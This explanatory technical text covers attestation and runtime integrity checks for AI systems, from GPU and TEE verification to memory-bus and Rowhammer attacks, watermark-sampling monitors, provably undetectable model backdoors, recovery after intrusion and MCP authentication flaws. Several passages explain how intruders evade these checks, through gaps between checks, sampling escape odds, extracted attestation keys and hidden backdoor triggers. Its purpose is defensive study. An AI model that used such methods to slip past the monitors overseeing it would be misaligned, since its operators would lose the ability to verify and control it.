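A program inside the protected virtual machine can verify the GPU. It collects a chain of five certificates, some from the GPU and some from the driver, and replaces the last with its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, verifies the signature on the GPU's measurement report, and downloads signed files of reference values for the driver and firmware in use. The GPU fails verification if any measurement differs from the permitted values. If all the checks pass, the user can put the GPU into service.

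Two valid reports do not show that the two processors are in the same machine. An intruder could combine a report from the client's CPU with one from a GPU elsewhere. Spina and colleagues therefore require the verifier to derive the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the CPU's, for example as H(*n* ‖ H(TLS public key)). The verifier can recompute this value, and a report made for another connection will not contain it. A server with eight GPUs has to produce eight GPU reports, and the whole server fails if any one of them fails.

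Customers can compare the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's list, but they cannot examine most of what NVIDIA measured. Gu and colleagues found that the kernel driver was the only open-source part of the system. NVIDIA's patents and a presentation on the design identify different processors inside the GPU as the source of the attestation report. The researchers could not determine which is right, or how the GPU loads the firmware of one of its security processors.

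To test what they could reach, the researchers read the entire 16 MB control area of two H100s from the host, four bytes at a time. The GPU in ordinary mode returned a non-zero value for 7.94% of the reads. The GPU in protected mode did so for only 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, and returned zero for nearly all the rest. NVIDIA does not document what most of these fields do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would be useful to an intruder.

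They also found that the encryption leaves some information exposed. The host could read the headers of messages between the driver and the GPU, and a table showing where in memory to find them. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than small ones. Someone who controls the host could use this information to guess what kind of operation is in progress, but not to read the data. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and making the timing more uniform.

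### Repeating the check while the system runs

A new nonce proves that the signature is new, but the measurements it covers may date from start-up. A server can pass and then, an hour later, load an intruder's code. Spina and colleagues propose repeating the appraisal for as long as the system runs, using three layers of evidence:

- **Platform:** whether the hardware is genuine and its firmware current.
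- **Image:** whether the software and model files match the approved versions.
- **Runtime:** whether the kernel is unmodified and the programs are behaving as expected.

If any layer fails, the whole machine is no longer trusted. Only the runtime layer can also return an alert, which operators can use while they are still learning what normal behaviour looks like.

The recommended interval between checks is 60 seconds. If a machine stops reporting for two intervals, the system publishes a failure, so an intruder gains little by silencing it. An intruder who alters the kernel just after a check may still have nearly a minute before the next one, enough time for about 18,000 requests at 300 requests a second. A shorter interval reduces that time but uses more computing power, and in a robot or factory controller the checks must not delay the control software.

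The appraisal takes place inside the protected area or next to it, and only the signed verdict leaves. This keeps private details inside and avoids sending gigabytes of memory contents over the network every minute, but outsiders must rely on a verdict they cannot recompute. A tampered appraiser could sign false passes, so the draft recommends measuring the appraiser's own settings along with the other files. Each verdict carries a higher number than the last so that an intruder cannot resend an old pass, and a public log makes it possible to notice a withheld or changed verdict.

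Several of the draft's controls are specific to AI. For model weights over 100 GB, it uses authenticated encryption instead of hashing the file at start-up. This computes a short tag from the encrypted contents and the key, and decryption fails if anyone has changed the file. Decryption still has to read every byte, but it checks the file in the same pass, which avoids a separate read for hashing. The tag shows only that whoever encrypted the file had the key. A separate signature identifies the model's publisher and covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads.

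The draft also measures the files that hold the system prompt, content filters and safety rules, so an intruder who removes a filter changes a measurement even if the weights are untouched. If the system looks up documents while answering, a signed list names the permitted sources, and the runtime layer blocks or reports connections to any others. The draft provides only a place to plug in outside tools for monitoring changes in the model's behaviour over time.

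Many attacks would leave no trace in this evidence. Spina and colleagues say that attestation of the infrastructure cannot cover prompt injection or the poisoning of training data. AI software often uses Python, which can load code while running that the file measurements may miss. In the kernel, the basic checks compare tables and lists of loaded modules, but an intruder with enough rights can attach code to kernel functions without changing any of these. Detecting this takes a list of all such attachments, which the draft recommends but does not require. An intruder who uses only permitted programs and connections can also stay within the expected behaviour.

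### Small devices

A cheap camera lacks the kind of TEE a server has. If its chip has no protected area, altered software can read the signing key and produce whatever evidence the verifier expects. Some small Arm chips have a modest alternative, TrustZone-M, which divides the chip into a Secure World for keys and critical code and a Normal World for everything else.

The Secure World is usually too small for a model. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a development board whose Secure World had 64 KB of working memory, but the compressed image-recognition model needed about 76 KB. Putting the recognition software there would also add tens of thousands of lines of code to the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any of them could expose the keys.

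VECODI runs the model in the Normal World's memory and has the Secure World lock and unlock that memory around each use:

1. The model's owner installs the recognition code and the model, with the sensitive part of the model encrypted. The Secure World stores the decryption key and a hash of the approved files.
2. To prepare a session, the Secure World checks the files against the hash, locks the memory that holds them and decrypts the sensitive part.
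3. For each request, the Secure World checks the user's signature and a counter. It then turns off interrupts, the signals that let other software take over the processor, and unlocks the memory.
4. The recognition code reads the sensor, runs the model and returns a result. The Secure World clears the working memory, locks the rest again and signs the result.

Kiri and colleagues point out that remote attestation certifies what software is installed, but not what the device then computes. The signature produced in their last step covers the code, the model's identity, the counter, the settings and the output, so it ties each result to one complete run. The counter serves as a nonce because the device rejects any number it has already used. It also limits how many queries a user can make, which slows down anyone trying to copy the model by studying its answers.

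The protection added little to the running time:

| | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| One recognition without VECODI | 1,160.93 ms |
| One recognition with VECODI | 1,161.76 ms |
| Signing the result | 230.38 ms more |
| Preparing a session | 76.57 ms |
| Code in the Secure World | 1,523 lines, against 34,865 if the recognition software ran there |

The paper's headline overhead of 0.07% excludes the signature, on the grounds that any design with signed results needs one. For a camera that doesn't currently send signed results, the signature would add about 20% to each recognition.

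The researchers ran one test for each type of attack. They tried to read the protected model, overwrite the code, reuse an old request, exceed the query limit and substitute another model's identity, and the device blocked every attempt. These tests confirm that the rules work as designed, but they could easily miss a flaw in the 1,523 lines of code that enforce them.

While interrupts are off, nothing else can take over the processor for more than a second per recognition, which would be unacceptable if the same chip had to stop a robot's motors. The paper suggests an extension that would allow interrupts. The paper's design also doesn't address physical attacks, the main worry for a camera within a stranger's reach.

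### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on server TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The first two worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed in October, works on the current type, DDR5.

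The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek, and Schneier adds that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

The cause is that Intel and AMD processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same value written to the same address always looks the same in encrypted form. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore see when a value repeats, and the researchers used these repeats to recover secret keys from TEEs on both companies' processors. In some cases these included the attestation keys of fully updated machines that verifiers still trusted.

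Losing an attestation key does more damage than exposing one server's data. Anyone who has the key can sign any measurement, with the right nonce and the hash of any TLS key, and the verifier cannot tell the result from genuine evidence. Researchers have used extracted keys against NVIDIA's protected mode to run AI workloads outside any TEE while still passing attestation.

An outsider could buy a suitable machine instead of using the victim's server, and use an owner's control of the kernel to extract the machine's key. If a model maker's key server accepts any genuine processor with approved software, the outsider can then use the extracted key to sign false evidence that the request comes from a protected machine, and receive the key to the model.

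Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media. A circuit in the processor does the encryption, so a software update probably could not remove the weakness. Spina and colleagues rely on the cloud provider's own security to prevent physical attacks, which is a problem for customers who chose a TEE to avoid trusting the provider. Gu and colleagues include malicious administrators with physical access to the machine and its memory among the attackers these TEEs are meant to withstand.

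A verifier can reduce the risk by accepting only processors from a list of known machines kept in buildings where physical access is restricted. This would exclude a server that an outsider bought and took apart at home, but it would not help against a technician who can reach a listed machine.

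## What counts as a clean system, and for how long

People often shorten a good attestation result to "the machine is clean", which means little without the reference used for the comparison, the parts it covered and the time it took place. For example, "the camera is clean" is too vague to test. A testable version is "At 09:00 today the camera's bootloader, kernel and model file matched the maker's list of 1 October".

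Even a formal verdict may not show what was checked. The draft by Spina and colleagues lets operators choose which layers of evidence to collect, and a layer they leave out does not count against the machine. A server whose operator checks only the hardware and the files can get the same overall pass as one whose operator also watches the kernel, so the draft requires operators to disclose which layers were active.

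### Four meanings of clean

Someone who calls an AI system clean may mean any of these:

- It matches approved measurements.
- It has no known unpatched flaw.
- It has a stated property, whatever its exact bytes.
- It behaves as intended.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. The property stated in the table is that the model scores at least 75% on a named image test.

| System | Matches approved measurements | No known unpatched flaw | Scores at least 75% | Behaves as intended |
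|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial PC with an old signed shim, before Microsoft revoked it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until someone exploits the flaw |
| Camera whose owner compressed the model again to save memory | No | Yes | Yes, if a new test confirms it | Yes |
| Robot whose model was secretly trained to ignore one kind of sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Server where a memory error changed one weight after loading | The file does, the copy in memory does not | No | No | No |

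The industrial PC became unclean, in the sense of having a known flaw, when ESET reported the problem, even though the PC and its shim had not changed. A list of approved measurements does not catch this unless someone keeps removing entries from it. Spina and colleagues require a check that every component is present in its declared version and that nothing undeclared has loaded. Comparing those versions with a public database of flaws is optional, so a server can pass with a flaw listed there.

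It also matters who sets the reference values. An intruder who steals a customer's deployment credentials could add malicious software to the customer's own approved list, and the altered server would then match it. The draft therefore splits the list. The platform vendor sets the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring programs, and the customer cannot override them. The customer still approves the applications, so an intruder with stolen credentials could still get malicious applications approved.

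Intended behaviour is the hardest to check because nobody can write down a reference value for it. A tester can try many inputs, but a camera captures far more scenes than any test contains.

### Proving a property instead of matching a file

A developer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on extra examples) creates a new file, so no reference value exists for it. A customer may care less about the exact file than about its history, such as whether the developer used a dataset that an independent reviewer had approved. Property attestation is a way to prove that a model has such a property. The verifier gets reference values from an authority it trusts and checks whether the signed measurements show that the property holds.

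Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that does this for large generative models. It treats a property as a relation between an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For fine-tuning, the relation is *M*′ = *F*(*M*, *D*, *T*), where *M* is the original model, *D* the dataset, *T* the training settings and *M*′ the result. The system produces the proof as follows:

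1. Someone requests an operation, names the inputs and adds a challenge number.
2. A protected virtual machine loads the inputs and hashes them as they enter its memory.
3. It runs the operation on the CPU and GPU, then hashes the outputs.
4. The processor's attestation system signs the operation, the challenge and the hashes, together with a measurement of the virtual machine. The evidence also covers the GPU.
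5. The verifier checks the signature and the measurement, then compares the hashes with the values from the authority.

The developer does not have to show the verifier the dataset or the model. Proofs can also form a chain, because the hash of *M*′ appears as an output in the fine-tuning proof and as an input in later ones. A customer could confirm that the same model that answered a prompt also scored 80% on a test and was fine-tuned on the approved dataset.

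A chain of proofs about a model's history does not certify that the history was harmless. A proof of fine-tuning is still valid if the reviewer missed poisoned examples in the dataset. A proof of evaluation shows that the model got a certain score, but not that the test included the right questions.

Large datasets often stay on an ordinary disk outside the protected area while the training program reads records in random order. If the program hashed the whole file before training on it, an intruder who controlled the host could change a record between the two steps. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record when the program reads it and combine the hashes by multiplication, so the order of reading does not affect the result.

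Suppose three records have the toy hashes 5, 7 and 11. The program can read them in any order and their product will be 385, which leaves a remainder of 94 when divided by 97. If an intruder replaces the record that hashes to 7 with one that hashes to 8, the product becomes 440 and the remainder 52. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime instead of 97. It also hashes each record together with its position number, so the result changes if the host returns record 3 when the program requested record 2.

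The researchers measured the overhead on a server with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Both times in each row come from inside the protected virtual machine, so they don't show how much overhead the protection itself adds. In the rows that use a dataset, the dataset stayed on disk.

| Task | Without proof | With proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
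| Training GPT-2 | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 12.8% |
| Computing text statistics for BookCorpus, a large dataset | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 73.9% |
| A single-prompt proof with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 197.9% |

Hashing the 15 GB Llama model takes about 27 seconds however many prompts follow, which explains the difference in overhead between the chat session and the single prompt. Each dataset record takes between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds to hash, so the proof hardly slows down training but takes up a large share of the time in any task that does little work per record. The paper reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, measured as a share of the total time including the proof. Even by that measure, the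 overhead for the Llama chat session is 11.39%.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also used an automated prover to check a formal model of their protocol. They assume the processor and GPU are sound and exclude attacks on the memory bus. An intruder with an attestation key extracted by a method like TEE.fail could therefore sign a false history for any model.

### The gap between check and use

The dataset on disk is also exposed to the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because an intruder can change it after it has passed a check. A designer can close the gap by copying the item to a place the intruder cannot write to, then checking and using that copy. VECODI does this on small chips by locking the model's memory between uses. This approach suits things that should stay constant, such as weights, but a running AI system also depends on things that have to change.

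| What changes after start-up | Ordinary cause | What a later check can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | None, they should stay constant | The approved weights |
| Adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model) | The owner adds one for a new task | A signature on the adapter and a record of the base model it fits |
| Plug-ins and tool connections | The agent gains a new MCP server | A list of approved versions, which someone has to maintain |
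| Configuration | The owner lets the agent read the calendar | The last settings the owner approved |
| Stored conversation | The agent saves notes on what its owner asked | Nothing, because every owner's notes are different |
| Programs and kernel data in memory | A program starts or a driver loads | Lists of permitted programs and drivers, and hashes of kernel tables |

Adapters are easy to overlook because, as Spoczynski and Melara explain, common adaptation methods add parameters without changing the original weights. The base model's hash stays the same even though the system's answers change. A useful measurement has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them, because an adapter that is harmless with one model may have an unknown effect on another. Some services also combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime. Spoczynski and Melara say current attestation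 systems cannot attest to such a combination while efficiently verifying each part.

Stored conversation is a harder case. Chantasantitam and colleagues can hash a chat history and tie an answer to it, which proves what text the model was given for that answer but not whether a stranger wrote part of it.

In the draft by Spina and colleagues, the runtime check on one important kernel table compares it with a hash that the monitor recorded at start-up. If an intruder altered the table before then, every later comparison would succeed, and only an earlier check could reveal the change. Monitoring of program behaviour has a similar weakness, because if an intruder is active while the monitor is learning what is normal, the intruder's activity may become part of the normal profile.

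### Memory errors that alter a running model

Weights can change in memory even if no program writes to them. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program activates one row repeatedly and fast enough, charge leaks from nearby rows and can flip a bit there. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, for years on ordinary computer memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce it in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000.

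Researchers found only eight bit flips in the four memory banks they tested, but one flip in the right place was enough to ruin a model. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. The weight's value is normally ±(1 + *f*) × 2^(*e* − 15). The top bit of the exponent adds 16 to *e*, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculation.

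The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models. ResNet50 normally identified 80.26% of test images correctly, but only 0.02% after a single bit flip. This was the worst result in 50 attempts, which took about half an hour per model. Each attempt moved the model in memory so that the faulty bit fell on a different weight. With one of the flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

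Most of the possible errors do less harm. Two of the four flips tested fell in the fraction instead of the exponent, and neither lowered any model's accuracy by as much as 0.1 percentage points. None of the flips found could do the same damage to models with 32-bit weights. The experiment shows that an intruder can wreck a model, which its owner would probably notice, but it doesn't show that the intruder can make the model give a chosen answer.

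The intruder needs to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, as customers of some cloud services can, but does not need access to the victim's files or programs. The attack also requires error-correcting code (ECC) to be off, which is the default on this type of card. ECC stores extra bits that the memory controller uses to repair a single wrong bit. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed AI workloads by 3% to 10%, and it takes up about 6.5% of the memory. They saw no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, though they could not say exactly why.

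Signature checks would not detect the attack, because the model file on disk never changes. Restarting the application reloads the correct weights, so an investigator who arrives later may find nothing wrong.

NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence, but it is no longer sufficient on some cards. GPUHammer had produced about 16 bit flips per gigabyte. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to activate the chosen rows more intensely and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models with ECC off. With that many, several errors sometimes fall in the same small group of bits. ECC on these cards can correct one error in a group and detect two, but three may cause it to silently change the data to another wrong value.

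On an A6000 with ECC on, the new attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also found one silent error. They used both kinds of error to gain administrator rights on the host computer. This is more serious than corrupting a model because it gives the intruder control of the software that runs the checks.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips when they tested the attack on GPUs with HBM (the memory in large server GPUs such as the H100) or GDDR6X, or on newer-generation GPUs with GDDR6. For the affected cards, they suggest stronger error correction, memory integrity checks and memory chips that count how often each row is activated. An administrator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the counter for these errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and silent errors do not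 cause the card to replace faulty rows.

### Checking a running model by sampling

Hashing all of a model's weights every few seconds would take too long on a phone or robot. A device can instead hash a few randomly chosen parts at a time, so an intruder who has altered any part risks detection at each check.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, built such a check for language models on Arm devices, to stop a reseller from replacing the manufacturer's model with another one. A language model is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The manufacturer adds a hidden watermark by slightly adjusting the weights of each layer so that, for certain secret inputs, the layer's output encodes a known string of bits.

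While the model runs in ordinary memory, a timer in the protected area starts a check after every 100 tokens (pieces of text) that the model generates. The protected area picks a few layers at random and receives copies of them. It runs each copy on the secret inputs and compares the bits it recovers with the expected string. If any bit is wrong, it stops the model and resets the device.

Suppose the model has *M* layers, an intruder has altered *t* of them and each round checks *k*. There are C(*M*, *k*) ways to choose the layers to check, and C(*M* − *t*, *k*) of those choices avoid every altered layer. The intruder therefore escapes one round with probability

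*p* = C(*M* − *t*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)

and escapes *r* independent rounds with probability *p*ʳ. The researchers' setting for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is *M* = 32 and *k* = 4. With one altered layer, *p* = C(31, 4) / C(32, 4) = 31,465 / 35,960 = 0.875, which is the same as 28/32, the share of layers that a round leaves unchecked. After 34 rounds the chance of escape is still 1.07%, and after 35 it is 0.93%.

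| Altered layers | Chance of escaping one round | Rounds until the chance falls below 1% | Tokens generated by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 35 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 17 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 0.569 | 9 | 900 |
| 8 | 0.295 | 4 | 400 |

The check therefore finds a replaced model quickly but takes much longer to detect a small alteration. It takes eight rounds on average to catch a single altered layer, and by then the model has written 800 tokens, enough for an agent to send a message or run a command. Sampling limits how long an intruder can keep using an altered model, but it does not prevent the first harmful action.

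The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The intruder cannot predict which layers the next round will check.
- The intruder cannot put the original layer back just before a check and remove it afterwards.
- The layers in the check are the ones the model is actually using.
- An altered layer always fails when the device checks it.
- Each round makes a fresh random choice.

Zhang and colleagues meet the first by making the choice inside the protected area. For the next two, they rely on a hypervisor that monitors the memory pages holding the model and blocks execution if anything modifies them. They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy and reports accurately on those pages. That assumption may be reasonable against a reseller who swaps a file, but it is much less reasonable against an intruder who has gained administrator rights and may be able to change the operating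 system too.

An altered layer might still pass the watermark check. In one test, the researchers retrained four layers of the Llama model, and all four failed the check. The researchers did not report a test with only one changed weight. A watermark averages only 20 bits per layer, and a small change might leave all of them intact on the secret inputs while changing the model's behavior on others. A hash would detect any change in the bytes, but takes longer to compute over a whole model. A monitor that watches for writes may miss a Rowhammer attack, which changes bits without any program writing to the page.

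The checks added an average of 9.3% to the models' running time with 4-bit weights and 8.3% with 8-bit weights. Running the whole model inside the protected area would have added 473% and 626%, respectively. A manufacturer can shorten the interval between checks or check more layers per round, but either change slows the model further.

### Limits in principle

Better engineering can shorten the time between checks, but three theoretical results concern changes that a check may miss however often it runs.

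Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compromised compiler in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler turns the source code that people write into a program a machine can run. Thompson's altered compiler recognised the source code of the login program and added a secret password to the compiled program. It also recognised the source code of the compiler itself and added both alterations to the new compiler. He could then delete the alterations from the source code, and the compiler would still add them each time someone used it to rebuild the compiler.

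Reading the source code of the compiler or the login program would not reveal the attack. The attack depends on the victim building everything with descendants of the same altered compiler. Someone can check for it by building the suspect compiler's source with an independent compiler, using the result to build the same source again, and comparing the second build with the suspect compiler. If the build process is repeatable, an unexplained difference exposes the alteration. The comparison fails if both compilers contain the same trick. Checking an AI system against approved measurements can miss this kind of alteration, just as a hash of the compromised login program would match if the maker had unknowingly built and signed it.

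Fred Cohen proved in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that no program can always correctly determine whether any other program is a virus, meaning that it spreads copies of itself. Suppose such a program, *D*, existed. Someone could then write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P* and spreads only if *D* returns "not a virus". *P* would spread if *D* returned "not a virus" and do nothing if *D* returned "virus", so *D* would be wrong in both cases.

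The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program and always gives an answer. It still allows detectors that catch most real viruses, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no verdict. It also does not affect a device that runs only programs on an approved list, because comparing hashes does not require predicting what a program will do. Whoever decides what goes on the list still has to make that prediction.

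Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues brought a similar problem to machine learning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They considered a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a model, and gave two kinds of construction for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

One kind of backdoor works with any model and uses digital signatures. The company supplying the model adds a component that checks whether part of the input forms a valid signature under the company's key. If it does, the model gives the output the company wants. Otherwise, it answers normally. A customer who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that the backdoor affects. This assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the customer does not look inside the model, where the extra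 component would be visible.

The other construction remains hidden even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. The company tampers with the random numbers used in training, and telling them from genuine ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof covers particular, fairly simple training methods. It does not show that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable, or that an ordinary intruder could plant one this well hidden. But if the mathematical assumption holds, no general test of a finished model can guarantee that it has no backdoors.

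Practical defences can reduce the risk from tampering without proving that a given model is clean. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues divides these defences into two groups: anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs or unusual behaviour during training, and model tolerance, which is meant to keep the model working properly despite successful tampering. Anomaly detection takes more computing power, and a designer can combine the two.

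Spoczynski and Melara point out that current methods lack an efficient way to link a model to evidence about its training data, so checks on the model alone may miss poisoned data. A proof of fine-tuning like the one described above provides this link. It would stop a company from secretly using a different training program if the verifier knows which program to expect, but it would not stop the company from supplying poisoned data that the reviewer fails to notice.

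### Restoring a clean state

After a break-in, the owner usually cannot list everything the intruder changed. An intruder with an administrator's session on the laptop assistant, for example, can alter the settings, the logs and the programs that would report the changes. Rebuilding the system from known parts is therefore safer than trying to find and undo each change.

Before erasing anything, the owner should disconnect the machine and copy its storage and logs for investigation. Logs held on another machine are more useful, because the intruder may not have been able to edit them. The owner mainly needs to find out when the intrusion began, because that date determines which backups and saved files are safe to use.

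The owner then reinstalls from the lowest affected level upwards, because a new operating system does not remove altered firmware and a new AI application does not remove an altered kernel. The owner should get the installation files from a different machine and check their signatures there, since compromised software can report that a bad file is good. The owner also has to fix the original weakness before reconnecting, because the last approved version still contains it and the intruder can use it again.

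Keys come after the reinstallation. If the owner creates new ones while the intruder still controls the machine, the intruder can copy those as well. The owner should assume that the intruder has every secret the machine could read, including:

- the gateway's token or password;
- access tokens for mail, files and cloud services;
- private keys for encrypted connections;
- any key that decrypts the model.

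Deleting a token from the laptop does not affect the intruder's copy, so the owner has to cancel the token at the service that accepts it. An intruder may also have added a phone as a node, and restoring the list of paired devices from a backup would let that phone back in. It is safer to remove every device and pair the genuine ones again.

Larger operators can tie this step to attestation. Spina and colleagues describe a system that issues or renews a program's credentials only while its machine is passing the checks.

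The owner of a machine cannot replace some of its keys. The hash of the manufacturer's signing key may be burned into fuses, as with the leaked Boot Guard keys, and an attestation key belongs to one processor. If an intruder may have extracted an attestation key, installing a new operating system does not help, and verifiers should stop accepting that processor. The owner may have to replace the hardware.

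Saved data is the most difficult part, because the owner wants it back and no maker has signed it. The risk depends on how the system will use it:

- **Model weights** can come from the maker's signed file. If the signed model itself has a backdoor, reinstalling it brings the backdoor back, and the owner needs a different model.
- **Adapters trained on the device** have no outside reference. The owner can retrain them from examples that predate the intrusion, or do without them.
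- **Settings** are usually short enough to enter again from a written list. Copying the old file may also copy a permission that the intruder added.
- **Plug-ins** should come from their publishers, in current versions.
- **Stored conversations and notes** can influence the agent whenever it reads them. An intruder's sentence among hundreds of real notes may look harmless to a virus scanner, which looks for programs.
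- **Photos and documents** are safer for a person to open than for an agent to act on, so the owner can keep them where the agent has no access until someone has reviewed them.

A cautious owner discards every note the agent wrote after the estimated start of the intrusion and reads through the rest. This loses some useful memory, and it fails if the estimate is too late. Recording the source of each note makes the decision easier, since the owner can keep notes based on direct requests and drop those based on web pages or messages from strangers.

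Reloading the model on a GPU that has suffered Rowhammer errors corrects the weights, but the weak memory cells remain, and an intruder who has mapped them can try again. After an uncorrectable error, the affected NVIDIA cards replace the faulty row with a spare at the next reset. According to Lin and colleagues, a card counts as defective after nine such errors in one bank or 512 in total. An intruder can use up a bank's spares, after which errors in that bank persist through every restart. The researchers used up one bank's spares in less than 18 hours.

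## Checking who is connecting

After rebuilding the laptop assistant and cancelling its old tokens, the owner still has to decide which connections the new gateway will accept, because even an unaltered gateway can accept a stranger's connection as the owner's.

### One request through a gateway

Suppose a company runs an AI model and some document tools on a server behind a gateway, and the assistant on an employee's laptop sends a request to search the documents.

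1. The network carries the request to the gateway, unless a firewall drops it.
2. The gateway presents a TLS certificate, and the assistant checks that it belongs to the company's server.
3. The assistant sends an access token, a credential showing that someone has granted it access.
4. The gateway checks the token.
5. If the token passes, the gateway forwards the request. Otherwise it replies with an error and forwards nothing.

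A separate service, the authorization server, logs the employee in and issues the token. A typical token names its issuer, its intended recipient and its expiry time, and carries the issuer's signature. The gateway should accept it only if the signature is valid and all three details are right. At 10:00, it would treat these tokens as follows:

| Token | Issuer | Intended recipient | Expires | Result |
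|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's current token | Company login server | Document gateway | 10:30 | Accept |
| One an intruder made | Intruder's own server | Document gateway | 10:30 | Refuse, unknown issuer |
| One the employee sent to a calendar service | Company login server | Calendar service | 10:30 | Refuse, wrong recipient |
| One from an old log file | Company login server | Document gateway | 09:30 | Refuse, expired |
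| A copy of the employee's current token | Company login server | Document gateway | 10:30 | Accept |

The recipient check matters if an intruder controls the calendar service, which receives genuine tokens from every employee who uses it. Without the check, the intruder could use those tokens to read the documents.

The gateway can't detect the theft in the last row, because nothing in an ordinary token ties it to one laptop. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived tokens, which limit how long a stolen copy works. The protocol also requires clients to send the token in a header and never in the web address, which programs often write to logs.

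The client has to send its token with every request, and the server has to match each request to the right client. The MCP Python SDK, a library for building MCP programs, had a flaw in this matching. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482*, a client that knew another client's session ID could bypass the separation between them. The IDs were random, so an intruder first had to find one, for example in a log. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw by recording who had opened each session. Servers that keep no sessions were never affected.

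### Network reachability

A firewall can block an intruder before the gateway checks any credentials. Making the gateway listen only on localhost has a similar purpose, but web pages in the owner's browser can still connect to it, as they did in the OpenClaw case.

Browsers attach two headers that help a local server check who is connecting. "Origin" names the website that made the request, and "Host" names the address in the requested URL. The server can refuse any request with an unexpected value in either one. This works against a web page, which cannot change these headers, but not against a program already running on the laptop, which can set them to any value.

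Developers do not always get this protection automatically. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) describes an older component of the MCP Python SDK that accepted WebSocket connections, which web pages can keep open, without checking either header. The SDK had the protection for other connection types, but CIRCL's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* (2025) reports that it was off by default for local servers without authentication until version 1.23.0.

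### Pairing and certificates

Pairing gives a new device a lasting identity. When a phone pairs with the laptop assistant, each device creates a key pair and sends the other its public key. The phone can later prove its identity by signing a fresh random number from the laptop, much as a camera signs a nonce during attestation.

The first exchange is the weak point because an intruder between the two devices could substitute other keys. Many systems therefore show a six-digit code on both screens, calculated from the keys, and ask the owner to compare them. If an intruder has substituted a key, the codes will probably differ. But there are only a million codes, so a computer can quickly generate keys until it finds some that produce matching codes. To prevent this, a device sends a hash that commits it to its contribution before it sees the other's. The intruder then has a one-in-a-million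 chance per attempt.

A camera without a screen can't display a pairing code. Its maker can print a secret on the label for the owner to scan, or the camera can accept new devices only for a minute after someone presses a button. Anyone who can reach the camera can read the label or press the button, so the security of both methods depends on where the camera is mounted.

Certificates suit larger groups of devices. In ordinary TLS only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS the device does too. The operator gives each camera its own private key and a certificate that links the matching public key to the camera's name. During the handshake, the camera signs data from that connection. The gateway checks the signature and confirms that the certificate came from an authority it trusts and is still valid. An intruder who copies these messages can't reuse them on another connection,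 whereas a copied token would work.

In exchange, the operator has to issue, renew and revoke all the certificates. A camera that misses a renewal loses its connection, and the smallest chips may not be able to run TLS. If the gateway ends the TLS connection and passes the camera's name to the server in a header, the server must accept that header only from the gateway. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the server directly can claim to be any camera.

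Both methods also fail if every device of the same model contains the same secret. An intruder can buy one robot, extract the secret and use it to connect to everyone else's. Replacing the secret with another shared one doesn't help, because the intruder can extract the new one from the same robot. The maker has to give each device its own key.

Neither pairing nor a certificate shows what software the device is running, which takes attestation.

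### How an MCP client gets a token

An owner who wants an assistant to read documents on another company's server could give it their password, but the assistant could then do anything the owner can. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets the owner approve access without sharing the password. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a desktop assistant obtains a token from the authorization server and presents it to a file store's MCP server, which validates it.

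In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification, the process goes like this:

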